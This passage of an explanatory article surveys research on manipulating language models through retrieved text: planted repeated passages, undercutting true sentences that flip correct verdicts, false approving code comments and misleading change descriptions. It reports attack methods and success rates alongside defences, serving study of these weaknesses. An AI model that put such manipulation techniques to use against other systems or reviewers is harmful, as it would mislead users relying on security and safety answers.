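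Models also make this mistake when they read all the passages together. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Their method reduced this effect by up to 79.2%. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models prefer reworded repetition to independent evidence when no other passage contradicts the claim, but resist repetition better when one does. This suggests that a search program should look for pages that contradict the claim.

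### Correct minorities and scattered evidence

Even a vote among honest, independent authors can produce a wrong answer. If the Garden repaired its exits yesterday, nine older reports may list them as locked and only the newest as working. An inspector's record also counts for one vote, the same as a travel blog that repeats a rumour. Weighting the votes helps only if the system already has information that the inspector is more reliable.

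Often few of the retrieved passages are relevant, so there are few votes to count. If only the inspection record answers the question about the exits, one planted passage produces a tie.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need several of them. A guest may ask for the cheapest hotel within ten minutes' walk of the station, when one page gives the prices and another the distances. The model may reply "I don't know" to each page because neither is enough alone. In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from different documents, an adapted version of RobustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each.

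RobustRAG can also give the model several passages at a time, but then one planted passage can corrupt the whole group's vote. With groups of three, ten passages produce only four votes, so an attacker can control a quarter of the votes with one passage.

### Reputation, signatures, citations and refusal

A reputation score is most useful for sources with a long public record, such as newspapers, and least useful for new websites. A system could give new sites little weight, which would make the Harbour owner's six websites much less effective. But it would also give little weight to a new blog by an honest guest reporting a locked exit.

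Digital signatures could make the votes easier to count. If the inspection office signs its reports, software can verify that they are genuine and give each verified publisher one vote. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a proposed protocol that uses cryptographic provenance to make answers verifiable. But a signature doesn't show that a statement is true, and one person can sign as six companies unless someone checks who owns them. An unsigned claim of authority is worse, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when the claim is unauthenticated.

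With citations, the user still has to judge the sources. Citations help when the user can recognise a source, such as when a warning about the Garden comes from the Harbour's own website. But six unfamiliar sites with different names would look like independent confirmation. An answer could at least state how many publishers support it and whether any disagree, which a plain list of links does not show.

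Telling the model to be careful can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt, the model endorsed the planted answer to 61 of 100 HotpotQA questions, up from 35.

The system can also refuse to answer when sources conflict. In Lee and Kim's main test with six planted passages, the model Qwen2.5 72B refused 36.0% of the time, gave the attacker's answer 21.2% of the time, the right answer 18.9% and some other answer 23.8%. With ordinary search results and no attack, it was right 46.7% of the time. Refusing prevented many false answers, but the attack still cut the share of right answers by more than half.

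A strict rule makes this kind of sabotage easier. If a system refuses whenever the margin is less than two votes, an attacker can turn the original 8-to-1 vote into a refusal by replacing three passages, although reversing the vote takes four. For a safety question, a refusal that explains the conflict may still be the best response, since the guest can phone the Garden and ask. But a guest who doesn't phone may book the Harbour instead, as its owner wanted.

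## One true sentence that changes a correct conclusion

Voting among sources and checking claims against evidence can each stop a false statement, but an attacker can also mislead a model with a true one. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, the one-relation attack, in which the attacker adds a single sentence that the model's existing evidence already supports. The model then drops a correct answer, even though all the original evidence is still there.

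### The unstated step from evidence to conclusion

Suppose an inspection record says that all six of the Garden Hotel's emergency exits opened in a test on the afternoon of 12 May. The travel assistant concludes that the exits work. This conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that exits that open in a test will also open for guests. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a warrant.

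If the owner of the Harbour Hotel claimed that the exits are locked, the record would contradict the claim. The owner could instead write, truthfully, that the inspectors tested the exits only in the afternoon. Without reporting any fault, this makes a reader wonder whether the exits are locked at night. A remark that weakens the warrant for a conclusion without asserting the opposite is an undercutter, an idea from the philosopher John Pollock.

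Undercutters are often good arguments. If the inspectors had tested only two of the six exits, the assistant should be less sure. Hu and colleagues therefore aim for sentences that follow from the source. They argue that such a sentence adds no information, so the right answer must be the same with or without it.

### A safe operation in an unsafe function

In the paper's main example, a function reads a log file into a 512-byte buffer and inserts the text into a web page. Any HTML or script in the log may end up in the page too, which is a well-known security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged the function vulnerable, with a stated confidence of 0.93.

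The attacker then added a true statement, presented as an analyst's note, that the function reads at most 511 bytes at a time, so the end marker it writes after them stays inside the buffer. The note did not call the function safe. Luna now judged the function safe, with a confidence of 0.98, although the code still had the HTML flaw.

The note is not a very good example of an undercutter, because it doesn't weaken the reason for calling the function vulnerable. It addresses a different problem, writing past the end of the buffer. Luna seems to have concluded that the whole function is safe because one operation in it is safe.

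### How one weakened reason can reverse an answer

Hu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why one sentence can be enough. Each possible answer has a score, and each warrant adds something to it. Let γ be the correct answer's lead over its rival, d the part of that lead that comes from one warrant, and t the fraction by which the sentence weakens the warrant. The new lead is

γ − d × t,

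so the answer changes if d × t is greater than γ.

Suppose three reasons give "vulnerable" 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 points, for a total of 3.2, and "safe" has 2.2, so "vulnerable" leads by 1.0. A sentence that weakens the first reason by 60% changes the lead to 1.0 − 2.0 × 0.6 = −0.2, and "safe" wins. Removing the second reason completely would still leave "vulnerable" 0.2 ahead. The attacker therefore needs to find an important reason that a true sentence can weaken enough to change the answer.

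These scores are hypothetical, and Hu and colleagues did not measure them in real models. Their formula also leaves out the possibility that a sentence adds points to the rival answer, as the note about the buffer may have done.

### Results for eighteen models

The experiment used 1,000 medical questions, each with a study abstract and a correct answer of yes, no or maybe, and 1,000 C or C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. Luna wrote all the attacks with access to the correct answers. It identified the warrants in the evidence, chose an important one that seemed open to doubt, and wrote up to ten sentences about it. The researchers tried these sentences one at a time on each item that the tested model had first answered correctly. An attack succeeded if any sentence produced a wrong answer.

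| Models | Medical, first sentence | Medical, best of ten | Code, first sentence | Code, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight proprietary | 18.6% | 57.8% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Ten open-weight | 25.8% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

The best-of-ten rate, averaged over both subjects, was 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. The attack was weaker when Luna had to choose one sentence without testing any on the target. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions, the rate fell from 47.6% to 26.8% on those questions and from 42.9% to 20.5% on code.

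In successful attacks on proprietary models, the wrong answer had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 in 48.6% of medical cases and 74.1% of code cases. The medical figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the most confident wrong answer among the attempts. Still, a system that accepted only confident answers would have let many of these errors through.

Discussion among models did not help. Hu and colleagues had Luna and two open-weight models read the same planted sentence, answer separately, and then reconsider after seeing each other's reasons. They chose 464 cases so that the majority was wrong in half of them before the debate. Afterwards, 55 of the 232 correct teams had become wrong and only 11 of the 232 wrong teams had become correct, so the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. Because the researchers set the starting rate, it doesn't measure how often the attack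 misleads a team. They also didn't test the models reconsidering alone, so the exchange of reasons may not have caused the whole increase.

### What the best-of-ten measure hides

A best-of-ten rate combines the effect of the sentence with the effect of asking repeatedly. Even with no attack, a model that guessed at random between two answers would be wrong at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. This matters most for the open-weight models on code, which were right only 54.4% of the time before the attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

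Those models were not answering at random. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, called about 94% of the functions safe, until the planted notes made it call most of the harmless ones vulnerable. But it had recognised only 31 of the 500 vulnerable functions, so many of its correct "safe" answers probably didn't come from understanding the code. The rates for the stronger models are better evidence that a sentence can overturn sound reasoning.

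Another weakness of the medical rate is that it counts any wrong answer as a success, including a change from "yes" to "maybe", which is a fairly mild response to a true caveat.

A smaller test, with Luna as both attacker and target, separated some of these effects. It used three sentences for each of 100 medical and 100 code items.

| Added sentence | Medical success | Code success |
|---|---|---|
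| Undercutter aimed at an important warrant | 55% | 37% |
| Undercutter aimed at a minor warrant | 27% | 21% |
| Neutral restatement of a detail | 11% | 28% |

Casting doubt on the right step clearly made a difference on medical questions. On code, a neutral restatement worked almost as often as the full attack, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Drawing attention to a detail may be enough to change an answer about code, which would fit the buffer example. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, since the test had no control group that answered again without an added sentence.

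### How well the source supported the sentences

The instructions asked for true sentences, but the experiment did not guarantee that they were true. When Hu and colleagues had Luna check its own successful attacks against the source, it accepted 386 of 438 medical sentences (88%) and 390 of 407 code notes (96%). The accepted sentences and notes alone changed 52.5% of Luna's correct medical answers and 55.2% of its correct code verdicts.

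The same model wrote and judged these sentences, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Its instructions also allowed "reasonable interpretations" of the source, which can add something the source does not strictly imply. If a sentence does that, the argument that the right answer cannot change no longer holds. A check by human experts would show how many of the sentences strictly follow from the source.

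The planted sentences were also hard to find. In a separate check for inconsistencies, Luna identified the planted sentence in 7.5% of the medical successes and 8.8% of the code successes. It also flagged something in 25.6% of the unaltered medical abstracts.

### Comments that failed to fool code reviewers

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one security flaw, and added comments claiming that a security team had already approved the code or that another system made it safe. Some comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

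| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |

None of the eight models changed significantly. The test could have missed a small effect, since even five newly missed flaws with none newly found would have given p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But it would very probably have detected a loss of ten percentage points.

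### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted. Thornton compared newly found flaws with newly missed ones, while Hu and colleagues counted only correct answers that became wrong. By Hu and colleagues' measure, Thornton's comments would have succeeded on 12 of the 72 flaws that Llama had found, or 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate would be about 1%, so counting can't explain the whole difference.

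Thornton's flaws were also easier to find. Ordinary analysis programs could detect all of them, and the five commercial models found 89% to 96% when the code had no comments, while the proprietary models in the other experiment averaged 64.0% on code. In the additive model, Thornton's comments probably had to overcome much larger leads. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading context had 1.3 to 2 times as much effect on flaws that require reasoning as on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

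Claims about an earlier review can also change how many flaws a model finds. When told that an automated analysis had marked C and C++ code "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points fewer flaws than when told it was "VULNERABLE". GPT-5.2 found about 9 points more when told the code was "SAFE", perhaps because the claim made it search more carefully.

Thornton's comments were fixed in advance, whereas Luna could try ten sentences tailored to each function. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) submitted code changes that restored old flaws but were described as improvements. With one attempt per change, the attack got past GitHub Copilot 35% of the time. When the attackers could revise their descriptions, it got past Claude Code 88% of the time. The products differ, so revision may not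 explain the whole gap, but revision also made false claims of permission in emails far more effective.

Attackers have begun to try such texts on real systems. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detectors. Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that in tests on seven models, an attack's success depended less on blunt manipulation than on the ratio of deceptive comments to code.

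The truth of the note may also matter. Thornton suggests that models have learned to distrust comments, because comments in real code are often wrong, and that they can check a comment against the code. A model that checks carefully can catch a false claim that the code filters its input, but it has no reason to reject the note about the buffer, which matches the code.

Not every true note is harmful, however. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models true and false notes about the same operations in code from PrimeVul, which Hu and colleagues also used. True notes barely changed accuracy. False assurances that a missing safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Luna chose each of its notes to mislead, whereas Liu and Gao did not select their true notes for that purpose.

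### What fact-checking can and cannot catch

Checking facts helps when a claim is false and the system can see the evidence. Liu and Gao had a model verify each note against the code in a separate step, then showed the reviewing model which notes had failed. When notes contained false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model and by a smaller, non-significant amount for a second. In an experiment by Breitinger and colleagues, a small model accepted a planted note that identified the rhinoceros in some photographs as a triceratops. Once the model could open the photographs, it reported that they contradicted the note.

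The note about the buffer would pass the same check. To catch the mistake, a system would have to keep the original reason for the verdict, which was that the log can put HTML into the page, and check whether the note addresses it. Hu and colleagues propose a check like this, which compares the old and new conclusions against all the evidence, but they have not tested it. The system couldn't simply restore the first answer, because a true note can also point out something the model had missed.

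When the task doesn't need the text, removing it avoids this judgement. When Mitropoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions of the code changes and told Claude Code to ignore such claims, it caught about 94% of the flaws it had previously missed. Thornton advises against removing comments, because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when they were removed. But its rate was also 89% on code that never had comments, so this is weak evidence that removal does harm.

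A travel assistant can't remove everything that strangers write about hotels, because it needs some of that text to answer. Fact-checking wouldn't remove the sentence about the Garden's exits, because the inspectors did test them only in the afternoon. The assistant would still have to notice that nothing in the record suggests anyone locks the exits at night.
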